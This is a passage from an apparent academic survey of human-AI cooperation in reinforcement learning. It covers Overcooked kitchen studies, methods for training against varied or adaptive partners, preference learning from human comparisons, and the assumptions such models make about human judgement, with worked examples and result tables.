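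Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more overall than the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents that had never trained with a human model usually acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model kept to the shorter route when it was carrying a plate to the pot, but tended to go along with the person's choice when it was carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues describe these informal observations as speculative.

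People also learned the habits of the agents trained without a human model. In a cramped kitchen, these agents always delivered soup by a route through the top right corner, even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to stay out of the way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why these agents did less badly with people than with a simulated human. People can make up for an inflexible partner, so a good team score doesn't show that the AI did its share of the adapting.

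### Training against varied partners

Another approach is to train one AI to work with people who behave differently, rather than ask them all to keep to one policy. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that the main difficulty is producing a varied set of training partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains many agents by self-play and keeps copies from earlier in their training, when they were less skilled. A new agent then learns the best response to this whole population. When paired with unfamiliar agents and with people, it scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a model of human players. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

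Bhambri and colleagues, whose simulation had lower returns with three human policies, tested the AI with the partners it had trained with, while Strouse and colleagues tested theirs with new ones. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the kitchen, an AI that trains only with someone who takes a bowl learns to pass every time. It earns 10 with that person and 4 with someone who fetches. An AI that trains with both and can see what they are doing earns 10 with the first and 8 with the second. Training with varied partners helps when the next partner is different from the last, and Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained for one person's plan may not transfer well to other people.

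Training partners have to differ in their conventions without sabotaging the game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which finds different conventions by looking for partners that do badly with one another. A partner trained this way may learn to spoil the game when it recognises a stranger, so CoMeDi includes a safeguard. In an Overcooked study with 25 people, teams with the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version without the safeguard and 2.08 for self-play. People playing with an expert human averaged 3.25. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a generative model to produce the training partners, and adjusts it with a small amount of data from real players.

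A population of partners trained only for the game's score can still omit the way a particular person wants to play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ruins this player's plan because its training partners all made onion soup.

Even when such agents score well, they may not be cooperating. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured how often one player's action supplied something the other player then used. If a person puts an onion on the counter and the AI picks it up and cooks it, this counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth. In the study, 36 people played with four agents that had trained with varied partners, in one kitchen where either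 player could make soup alone and another where neither could. The table shows the share of people's attempts to cooperate that the agent left unanswered.

| Agent | Cooperation optional | Cooperation required |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 81% | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 98% | 37% |

How much a team cooperated correlated strongly with its score where cooperation was required (0.81), but only weakly where it was optional (0.19). The percentages may overstate the failures, because the measure counts any onion on the counter as an offer, even if a person put it down for another reason. But the agents did no better with a program that placed onions on the counter for them as part of a fixed strategy. They left between 76% and 100% of its offers unanswered.

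Biswas and colleagues then added a bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward of three of these methods. Such exchanges increased during training, and the task score stayed about the same. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

### Partners who adapt back

A varied population usually consists of partners with fixed policies, but a person watches the AI and changes what they do. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review, finds that most research has studied adaptation by only the human or only the robot. It traces the first study of mutual adaptation to 2002, when a person and a software agent played a game of guessing each other's state of mind.

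Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, train an AI for partners who adapt back. The test is a kitchen with three possible salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each player. The players can't talk, so they have to settle on the same salad by watching each other. Training has three levels:

1. The researchers write simple policies by hand, each of which always makes the same salad.
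2. A set of partner agents trains with these fixed policies and learns to work out which salad the other player is making.
3. The AI trains with the partner agents, whose policies no longer change. They still respond to what the AI does, because responding is part of their policy.

At the second level, the partners learned to wait, committing to a salad after the other player in 85.5% of episodes. At the third level, the AI learned that its partner was waiting, so it committed first in 79.6% of episodes. When it did, the partner followed 84% of the time.

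The levels also keep the players from inventing a private code. When Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in the usual way, each agent succeeded every time with its own partner but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other pairs. With nested training, success fell by 5 to 28 percentage points when the partner was new.

All six AI designs tested did better with unfamiliar adaptive partners after nested training than after training with fixed partners. The paper's own design rose from 63% to 82%, and another rose from 53% to 87%. The unfamiliar partners came from the same training process with different random starting points, so they were probably easier to work with than people are.

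In a harder test, 25 people each played with the NestRL agent and with PACE, the strongest competing method, which had trained with fixed partners. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE (p = 0.024). Teams with NestRL also improved from one episode to the next, while teams with PACE did not. People rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it (4.92, compared with 6.64 for PACE).

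These ratings count against the idea that people are always better off when the AI does the adapting. NestRL succeeds in simulation largely by leading while its partner follows. People in Bhambri and colleagues' kitchen study found adapting demanding, but they had to work out for themselves what the helper was doing. Following may be easy if the leader commits early and clearly.

However, all three salads were equally good. In the Cooperation Game, the human cares which outcome the team reaches and the AI doesn't yet know which one the human prefers, so an AI that commits first may lead the team to the wrong one. Biswas and colleagues leave private goals to future work, but they tested partners who could make only some of the salads. With these partners, the AI learned to pick up a single ingredient and watch the reaction before committing. If the partner couldn't use the ingredient, the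 AI switched in 61% of episodes. The team succeeded in only 21% of the episodes where the AI switched, and in none where it didn't. Probing like this seems a more promising way to handle unknown preferences than leading, but it needs to become more reliable.

### Which part of the work people want

Human Flexibility lists what a person will accept, but not how much they like each item. A person in the kitchen may be willing to fetch a bowl but would rather take one. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) includes such preferences in the reward. In its example, a person and a robot unload a dishwasher. The person doesn't trust the robot with glasses, and the robot handles plates best, so the person should unload the glasses and other china while the robot unloads the plates and cutlery.

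The team's reward is the sum of three parts: one for finishing the task, one for the jobs the person likes doing, and one for the jobs that suit the robot. The robot knows the first and third parts and learns the second by watching the person. It assumes that the person chooses actions expecting the robot to do its part as well as possible. One version of the robot only acts on what it has learned. Another also steers towards situations where the person's next action will be informative.

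In a pilot study, five people cleared objects from a shared workspace with four different robots. By the third round, teams with the information-seeking robot earned 86% of the best possible reward, and teams with the simpler version earned 72%. Teams earned 62% with a robot that learned one combined reward instead of separating the three parts, and 48% with a robot that expected people to act as teachers. The last result is consistent with the concern that such pragmatic robots do badly with people who aren't trying to teach. However, five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests. In simulation, seeking information made no significant difference.

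Because the robot learns these preferences during the task, it can treat flexibility as a matter of degree and accept a division of labour that the person likes slightly less if the task or the robot gains enough from it. But the person's part of the reward depends only on their own actions, so it can't represent a preference about how the robot should work, such as the slow approach in the peg task. The reward in the Cooperation Game depends on both players' actions, so it can represent preferences about either player's work.

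## What the AI knows of the human's actions during training

In the Cooperation Game, training needs human moves as well as answers to questions. By default, Bhambri and colleagues assume that the person follows their policy throughout training, which can take millions of steps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people playing a cooking game typically make three or four moves a second. At that rate, the million steps of a simulated walking task would take a person between 69 and 93 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for the 1,400 comparisons.

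Bhambri and colleagues therefore describe a second way to train. The AI practises in a simulator, using its current policy to choose its own moves and an imagined human policy to choose the human's. The program records the joint behaviour and shows pairs of segments from it to the real person, who only has to judge them. The drawback is that the AI has to model how the human acts as well as what the human prefers.

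Access to Human Policy measures how much of the training uses the person's real moves:

access = Q / N,

where N is the number of training episodes and Q is the number in which the AI can ask for the human's actions. If a person plays in 100 of 1,000 episodes, access is 0.1. The ratio doesn't say which episodes these are, but Bhambri and colleagues always put them at the start. Once the budget runs out, their AI fills in random human actions.

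*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a game in which the AI can learn about the shared reward, which it doesn't see, from its partner's actions. The AI commits to a policy at the start of each episode, its partner responds, and in one version the AI then observes the partner's entire policy. If the partner always responds as well as possible, each response tells the AI something about the reward. In the small kitchen, if the AI commits to passing a bowl and the partner takes it, TP must be at least as good as FP. If the AI commits to loading onions and the partner fetches, FO must be at least as good as TO. The AI learns both facts without asking a question, but it still can't tell whether TP is better than FO. In the Cooperation Game, the human follows a policy chosen beforehand, so someone who always fetches will do so whatever the AI does. Their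 actions therefore don't reveal the reward, and the AI has to learn it from the labels.

### From two players to one

As explained in the background, a human with a fixed policy is part of the AI's environment. Write π(h | s) for the probability that the human chooses action h in state s. The players move at the same time, so this probability doesn't depend on the AI's action a. The chance of reaching the next state s′ is then a sum over everything the human might do:

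T′(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ π(h | s) × T(s′ | s, h, a).

The expected reward is an average of the same kind:

R′(s, a) = Σₕ π(h | s) × R(s, h, a).

Neither T′ nor R′ takes the human's action as an input. Together with the states, the AI's actions and the discount factor, T′ and R′ form an ordinary Markov decision process, which *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) calls the induced MDP.

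Suppose the AI is one step from a doorway and earns 1 for getting through. At each step, the human stands in the doorway with probability 0.2, so an attempt by the AI succeeds with probability 0.8. This is the same problem as the last step of the three-cell corridor, where one move in five failed, and with γ at 0.9 the expected return is again about 0.98.

The derivation requires the human's choice to depend only on the current state. If the human tends to stay in the doorway for several steps at a time, the state also has to record how long they have been there. Similarly, if the human picks one of several policies and the AI doesn't know which, the AI faces a partially observable problem unless the state includes the whole history of the episode, which contains all the evidence about which policy the human chose.

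Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction that works for planning may not work for learning. The AI has to know π and T to calculate the sums when it plans, but it can learn without knowing either by acting alongside the real human many times and averaging the samples. An AI with no access to the human's policy can't plan or learn in these ways.

The reduction gives a different problem for each human policy. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) uses a game in which two players gather two types of fruit. The program that plays the human plans its route as if it were alone, and the route depends on how much it values each type. Each set of values therefore gives the AI a different decision process. Solving one problem for the human and another for the AI and then combining the solutions doesn't generally work, because each player's best action can depend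 on the other's policy. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) proves this with a small example in which one agent's best first move changes when the other changes policy.

Specified Orchestration is the case where the human has exactly one policy and access is 1. The AI then has an ordinary single-agent problem with an unknown reward, which existing preference-learning methods can handle.

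The program can sometimes get full access without the person having to act. Bhambri and colleagues mention that the human could communicate the chosen policy instead. In the small kitchen, the person could say "I'll always fetch the bowl", and the program could fill in the rest. Describing the joint movements of a walking body this way would be much harder.

### The wrong imagined human

Without access to the human's actions during training, the AI optimizes its policy for an assumed partner. Suppose that in the small kitchen this partner is a random human, who takes the passed bowl half the time and fetches one the other half. Passing a bowl then earns (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 on average, and loading onions earns (0 + 8) / 2 = 4, so the AI learns to pass. If the real human always fetches, the team earns 4, when it could have earned 8 if the AI had loaded onions.

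| Imagined human | Average for passing | Average for loading | AI learns to | Earned if the real human fetches | Earned if the real human takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 7 | 4 | Pass | 4 | 10 |
| Fetches three times in four | 5.5 | 6 | Load | 8 | 0 |
| Always fetches | 4 | 8 | Load | 8 | 0 |

As calculated earlier, passing and loading are equally good when the human takes the bowl with probability 2/7. The AI chooses correctly as long as the imagined and real humans are on the same side of that threshold. Imagining a random human is therefore good enough if the real one always takes the bowl. Imagining a human who fetches three times in four is also good enough if the real one always fetches, because both lead the AI to the same action.

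Random actions also affect which segments the person judges. In the small kitchen they help, because they produce all four outcomes, including the TP segments that would never occur with a human who always fetches. In a longer task they would rarely produce anything useful. Suppose picking up a passed bowl takes five particular moves in a row, and the human has six moves to choose from at each step. A random human would manage this once in 6⁵ = 7,776 attempts. The stored segments would contain almost no handovers for the person to prefer, and the AI would gain almost nothing from passing bowls.

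### What happened when the real actions stopped

Bhambri and colleagues varied the AI's access to the human's actions in the three highway tasks and with the simulated cheetah, using PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. When the AI had access, a program again supplied those actions.

| Access | Highway | Cheetah | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Real actions throughout | Real actions throughout | Highest returns |
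| Partial | First 50% of training | First 10%, or 100,000 steps | Sharp drop as soon as real actions stopped |
| None | Random actions throughout | Random actions throughout | Much lower returns |

The results appear as learning curves averaged over three runs, with no table of final returns, so the size of the differences is hard to state precisely. The direction of the differences was the same for every task and algorithm.

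Bhambri and colleagues do not say whether they measured returns with the program's actions or with the random ones. If they used the random ones, it would be easy to explain why the drop was so sudden, and the drop would partly reflect a worse partner during the test rather than a worse AI. A cheetah whose front joints move at random will run badly whatever the AI does with the back joints, and an AI can't reliably rejoin the human's lane if the human's car is swerving.

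Even if the AI itself got worse, limited access can't be the whole explanation, because losing access doesn't erase what the AI has already learned. Continued training could erase it, as the small kitchen shows. Suppose the AI spends 100,000 steps with a human who always fetches, then continues with random human actions. It keeps every step in its memory and tries both of its own actions equally often. It will prefer loading as long as the human takes the bowl in fewer than 2/7 of the stored steps, which requires more than 3/7 of the steps, or about 43%, to be real. The share of real steps falls below this after about 233,000 steps in total, and the AI then switches from loading to passing. With 50% access, at least half of the stored steps are always real, so the AI would never switch.

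An AI would have kept loading onions if it had stopped training after 100,000 steps, or if it had used those steps to learn that this person fetches and then simulated a human who fetches. The experiments compare real actions only with random ones, so they show how much worse the AI does when it simulates a random partner, not how well it could do with the same limited access to the human's actions. Bhambri and colleagues recognise that modelling the human's policy is the natural next step and leave it to future work.

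### Whether full access to one policy gives an upper bound

Bhambri and colleagues call Specified Orchestration a "loose upper bound" on performance in the other cases, because its only difficulties are learning the reward and then learning a policy.

For a given human policy, more access can't reduce the best return the AI can achieve, since the AI can ignore information it doesn't need. This argument doesn't apply when comparing different human policies. If the human in the small kitchen always fetches, the team can earn at most 8, even with full access and a perfectly learned reward. If the human is willing to do either job and can see the AI passing a bowl, they can take it, and the team earns 10, which exceeds the supposed upper bound.

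The claim holds if the fixed human policy is half of a best policy pair, because the AI's best response then earns the pair the highest possible joint return. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls such a policy cooperative. Taking the bowl is cooperative in this sense, but fetching is not.

This condition should hold approximately in the simulations, because the human's policy was half of a program trained to control both players. A person might instead settle on a policy out of habit, or because they didn't think of a better one.

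The AI can't tell from a person's actions alone whether they reflect a preference or an oversight. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proves that for any policy a player might follow, there is some private reward under which that policy is part of a Nash equilibrium. Someone who always fetches items themselves may have overlooked the passing station, or may dislike being handed things. Even with full access to the person's actions, the AI would see the same ones in both cases, though it could tell the cases apart using preference comparisons that include a handover.

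Even when the condition holds, the upper bound is the return of the best policy, not the return a particular algorithm reaches in training. RUNE outperformed PEBBLE under Specified Orchestration, so PEBBLE's learning curve was not an upper bound. An algorithm that used its labels better could exceed either curve, even with less access.

### Imitating recorded play

The oldest alternative to a random imagined human is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recordings of people. The model takes a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action, and training makes the recorded actions as likely as possible. This is classification, with the same cross-entropy loss as the reward model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) used between 28 and 31 recordings of two people playing together for each of four new Overcooked kitchens. The researchers split the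 recordings into two sets and trained a separate model on each, so an AI could train with one model and be tested with the other.

In the small kitchen, the model only has to estimate how often the person takes the bowl. Suppose they do so 20% of the time, which makes loading onions the better action, at 6.4 against 5.2. If the AI sees ten decisions, the person has a 32% chance of taking the bowl in three or more of them, which would lead the AI to pass. With 30 decisions, the AI's chance of choosing the wrong action falls to 13%, and with 100 it falls to 2%. Even 100 decisions is a small number compared with a million training steps, though a real kitchen has far more states to cover.

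Carroll and colleagues showed that training with a model of this kind can help an AI work with people. But a model fitted to many people may not describe any of them. If half the people in the recordings always take the bowl and the other half always fetch, the fitted model takes the bowl half the time, as the random human does in this kitchen. More recordings won't help unless the model can distinguish the two groups.

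### Recognising a partner's strategy

Li and colleagues designed their method, TALENTS, to recognise which kind of partner it is working with. It doesn't use any human recordings. Instead, the researchers train a population of AI agents and record between 500 and 700 games among them. The method then has four steps:

1. A neural network compresses a stretch of 50 moves into eight numbers, from which a second network predicts the agent's next 50 actions. These eight numbers are the latent strategy. Agents that play in a similar way should get similar numbers.
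2. A clustering algorithm groups the latent strategies into types.
3. In each training episode, the program picks a type and uses the second network to generate a partner of that type. The AI knows the type, so it can learn a separate response to each.
4. When the AI meets a new partner, each type predicts the partner's next action. The types that predict well gain weight, and the AI uses its response to the type with the most weight.

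Because people change strategy, the last step includes a rule called fixed share. Suppose there are two types, takers and fetchers, and each acts as expected with probability 0.9. Under Bayes' rule alone, every fetch multiplies the odds in favour of "fetcher" by 9, so after 20 fetches the partner would have to take the bowl 21 times before "taker" became the more likely type. Fixed share redistributes part of the total weight equally between the types after every move. If it redistributes 40%, the setting Li and colleagues used, neither type's weight can fall below 0.2. If "fetcher" has weight 0.8 and "taker" 0.2, and the partner takes the bowl once, the weights become proportional to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which puts "taker" ahead. The actual method counts each observation less heavily and therefore takes longer to switch. When Li and colleagues replaced the partner halfway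 through a test, a version without fixed share did not detect the change and scored less in the second half.

TALENTS was tested with 12 unfamiliar AI partners, each rewarded for particular habits, such as washing plates or avoiding the grill. The table compares its average score with those of two other agents, when all three trained with a population of partners with varied habits. One is GAMMA, the earlier generative method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, and the other learned a response to the whole training population.

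| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Response to the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the last kitchen, neither player can make the meal alone, and the simplest agent did best. Li and colleagues suggest that the other two agents trained with so many unhelpful partners that they rarely earned reward to learn from. This is a serious limitation for the Cooperation Game because its most demanding tasks also require both players.

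They then recruited 119 people, who each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents in random order. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent. People also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the agent that had learned a response to the population, but the reported tests don't show the same advantage over GAMMA. Li and colleagues excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests imply that about 86 people remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

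### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

TALENTS updates its weights from the partner's actions, so it requires observing them. In a real kitchen, the other cook may be behind a wall. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, using a version of the same burrito-making game in which each player sees only the 7 × 7 cells around them. Their method, PIP, changes both the training partners and the AI's policy.

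To model partners, the method first trains a network on the two players' combined view, then trains a second network to produce similar latent strategies from one player's view. This helps the method distinguish partners who would look alike if part of their behaviour were hidden.

PIP gives the policy two kinds of prediction in addition to its observations. One estimates where the partner is now and where they will be up to 20 steps later. The other estimates what the partner will do, with separate predictions for their next few moves and their longer-term habits. The predictors learn from the partner's true positions and actions during training, but they don't receive this information when the AI is in use.

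Yang and colleagues tested PIP with 12 unfamiliar AI partners. They compared it with other methods, including GOAT, which also generates its training partners but searches for ones the AI cooperates with badly.

| Kitchen | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 | 165.5 | 163.3 |
| Ring | 125.8 | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| Hallway | 78.1 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Forced coordination | 25.4 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

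The advantage in the last kitchen is too small to be reliable, since PIP's standard error there is 8.9. In the open kitchen, better training partners alone raised GAMMA's score from 163.3 to 181.6, and adding both kinds of prediction raised it to 249.0. A larger network alone doesn't explain the improvement, since enlarging GAMMA's network lowered its score to 145.8. Training GAMMA's original network to predict the partner's position and action as a side task lowered the score to 88.7, and doing the same with the enlarged network lowered it to 96.0. When Yang and colleagues blocked the predictions from reaching PIP's policy, the score fell most with the partners who were out of sight most often, as one would expect if the policy used the predictions to infer what those partners were doing.

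In a study with 66 people, each participant played for two minutes with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Measure | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 476.0 | 370.4 | 355.7 |
| People who ranked it first | 48 | 8 | 10 |
| Predictability, out of 7 | 4.83 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Overall rating, out of 7 | 5.27 | 3.18 | 3.45 |

PIP did better than both other agents on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Yang and colleagues didn't compare PIP with TALENTS, and the two studies used different scoring and different views of the kitchen, so their results don't show which method works better with people.

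TALENTS and PIP had no access to their human partners' actions during training, yet both worked better with those partners than the methods they were tested against did. Lacking access to a particular person's actions therefore does much less harm when the AI has practised with plausible partners instead of random ones. PIP still needs full access to its simulated partners, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same information about people may be hard or expensive to collect.

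Both methods also start with a known reward for delivering food, which they use to train the AI and to produce competent partners for it to practise with. In the Cooperation Game, the AI has to learn the reward from the human's comparisons, so at first it cannot train such partners. One solution might be to record the person briefly and use an imitation of them to produce the first segments for comparison. Another might be to generate partners for many possible rewards, much as Li and colleagues gave their agents different habits. Either solution would need to be tested with the AI learning the partner's policy and the reward together, because a mistake about one can distort what it learns about the other.

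## What the models assume about human judgement and behaviour

Even an AI that could learn a person's policy and reward together would rely on assumptions about how people judge and act. Some are part of the definition of the Cooperation Game, and others come from the programs that act and answer questions in its experiments. If an assumption is false, the AI can learn the wrong reward from honest answers, and asking more questions may not correct the error.

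### The human knows a fixed reward

Neither the Cooperation Game nor an assistance game models a human who is still finding out what they like. In the Cooperation Game, the human fixes the reward before play begins, and in an assistance game, the human sees the reward parameter θ at the start.

In the small kitchen, a person who has never taken a passed bowl might expect it to be awkward and prefer FO to TP. Suppose they choose FO in 100 comparisons, then try taking a bowl, enjoy it, and choose TP in the next 50. The training program fits the reward model to all 150 answers, so the model gives TP a one-in-three chance of being preferred and still ranks FO first. The person would have to choose TP another 50 times for the model to rank the two equally.

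In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning. They adapted the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, such as slot machines. In each round, the human asks for one option, and the robot picks either that option or a different one. Only the human sees the reward.

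If the human already knows the payoffs and only occasionally asks for the wrong option, the robot can pick whatever the human has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues proved that with this strategy the total expected loss stays finite, no matter how many rounds are played.

The same robot can fail with a person who is still learning what they like. Suppose a person has onion or tomato soup every day. They know that they enjoy onion soup half the time. They would enjoy tomato soup four days in five, but they have never had it. They try it on the first day, and after that they always ask for the soup with the better record. The robot cooks the soup they have asked for most often, or the latest request if there is a tie. There is a one in five chance that they don't enjoy the first tomato soup. If that happens, they ask for onion soup every day from then on, the robot cooks it, and neither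 finds out that tomato soup is better.

A more helpful robot would sometimes cook each soup regardless of what the person asked for. Chan and colleagues proved that with such a robot, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, as long as the person asks most often for the option with the best record so far.

They also trained robots to help simulated humans choose among four options for 50 rounds, with a payoff of 0 or 1 in each round. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

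| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model of the human | Robot assumes the human already knows the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid 1, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options it is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
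| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the human's learning did more harm than good. The near-optimal learner had a small loss in the middle column because training produced only an approximately optimal robot.

The person who would do best alone is not always the best partner for an AI. A human who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because the robot can tell from each request whether the last choice won or lost. The robot can then do the learning for both. Chan and colleagues proved that this pair can match the best possible player of the ordinary bandit problem.

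In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the reward by watching someone learn. If the learner's average loss shrinks to zero, the observer can work out what to do by copying the learner's latest choice. In a task with only one state, the observer then loses at most 1 more in total than the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much each option is worth. Someone who has settled on TP behaves the same way whether FO is worth 8 or 1.

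A learner who keeps making mistakes reveals more about the relative values of the options, provided that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the learner's choices approach a known pattern of this kind, an observer can recover those values from how often the learner picks each option. Preference queries have an advantage here because the AI can ask about FO even if the person never chooses it.

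Neither study tested preference queries or real people. In both, the human learns about a fixed reward, so they don't cover changing tastes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result on preferences that react to the game suggests that case would be harder still.

### Preferences are complete and fit one number

The reward function gives every outcome a number, so it either ranks any two outcomes or makes them equal. Labelling in the Cooperation Game is stricter, because the human must pick one of the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that people often can't compare two options because they care about more than one thing.

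Suppose the person in the kitchen cares about speed and also about not being handed things.

| Outcome | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 10 | 2 |
| FO | 8 | 6 |
| FP | 4 | 5 |
| TO | 0 | 3 |

FO is faster and more comfortable than both FP and TO. TP is faster than FO but less comfortable, so a person can't say which of those two is better unless they know how much speed they would give up for more comfort.

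If they have to answer anyway, they may weigh speed and comfort differently each time. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort, TP scores 2 + 8w and FO scores 6 + 2w, so TP scores higher only when w is above two thirds. If every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the person chooses FO two times in three. A Bradley-Terry model would fit these answers well by assigning FO a value 0.69 higher than TP's, with some random error, and so would learn a mild preference that the person doesn't have.

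Benavoli and colleagues are most concerned that an AI may judge a person who reverses their answers to be unreliable, which gives it less reason to consult them. In their model, the AI can carry out a new plan at once, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose the AI believes that the plan gains 3 with probability 0.7 and loses 3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once earns 1.2 on average. Letting the person decide earns an average of 2.1 if the person is always right, and 3p − 0.9 if they are right with probability p. Acting at once is therefore better than letting the person decide when p is below 0.7.

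A person who is always right about comparable options but chooses at random between incomparable ones would fall below this threshold if more than 60% of the earlier questions were about incomparable options. The robot would then stop consulting them, even about plans they could judge correctly.

Whether a robot should defer to a human also depends on the robot's own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues proved that deferring to someone who makes mistakes is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of that person's utility. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned only a single best estimate from 30 noisy preferences never deferred, while robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did. The AI in the Cooperation Game trains on a single predicted reward for each step, so it resembles the robot that learned only a single estimate.

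An "equally good" button doesn't solve the problem, because if two outcomes were equally good, making one slightly better would settle the choice. But the person in the kitchen would probably still be undecided if TP took one second less. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they couldn't compare two clips, but then discarded the pair. Benavoli and colleagues use such answers as evidence by letting the person keep both options and fitting two or more utility functions to the choices. In a demonstration with 100 simulated choices, their method recovered two hidden utilities, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same.

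An AI that learned the two columns of the table could rule out FP and TO, but it would still need some way to choose between TP and FO. It can no longer choose by finding a best response, because there isn't a single return to maximize. How much this matters in practice depends on how often people face incomparable options, which we can't work out from theory.

### Labels follow total reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people notice everything that affects the reward but make random mistakes. The labelling oracle uses the same information and makes no mistakes. Real people have limited attention, which causes errors that aren't random.

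In the peg task, suppose a tilted plate loses 3 points and a fast approach loses 1. Segment A shows a level plate moving fast, worth −1, and segment B shows a tilted plate moving slowly, worth −3. Someone who notices both tilt and speed chooses A 88% of the time. Someone who watches only the speed sees a loss of 1 point in A and none in B, so they choose A 27% of the time. If the AI asks this person more questions, it will become more confident that the tilt doesn't matter.

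*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) allows for this by giving each feature of the task its own attention weight in the preference formula. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the answer. The robot starts with earlier teaching, such as demonstrations, and a diagnosis of which features the person taught well, which they neglected, and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones are worth close to nothing. It then picks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most, which are mainly about the neglected features. It can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that.

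In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the corrected starting beliefs raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions, compared with ordinary active preference learning. The explanations helped at first, but results later got worse when the person had neglected only one feature, because answers about a single feature can't show how to balance it against the others.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, with and without each change. After ten questions per task, the corrected beliefs and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and using both helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature in question, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

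The study tests a remedy for neglect but doesn't show how common neglect is. The researchers told participants which four things mattered, chose the neglected feature themselves, and gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The method would need changes to work in the Cooperation Game, because its diagnosis comes from earlier teaching and the person holding the peg can't demonstrate how to move the plate. However, someone who judges segments while also steering an arm probably has less attention to spare than these participants did, so the remedy may be needed more there.

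### People judge a teammate by the team's score

The reward in the definition of the Cooperation Game can include how the human wants the AI to behave, so the definition doesn't assume that people judge play only by the score. The experiments do assume this, because the oracle always prefers the segment with the higher score. The agents trained with varied partners, such as TALENTS and PIP, also learn from a known game score.

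*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a team's score predicts people's opinion of their AI teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to stack cards in order, but they can't see their own cards and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. The team scores between 0 and 25.

The researchers first measured how a range of AI agents behaved when playing with one another. Then 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. After each set, they answered questions about trust, predictability and mutual understanding, and the researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average game score, which gave them a reason to care about it.

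The table shows how strongly the rating correlated with the score and with some measures of the AI. One of the eight agents moved at random, and the last column leaves it out.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
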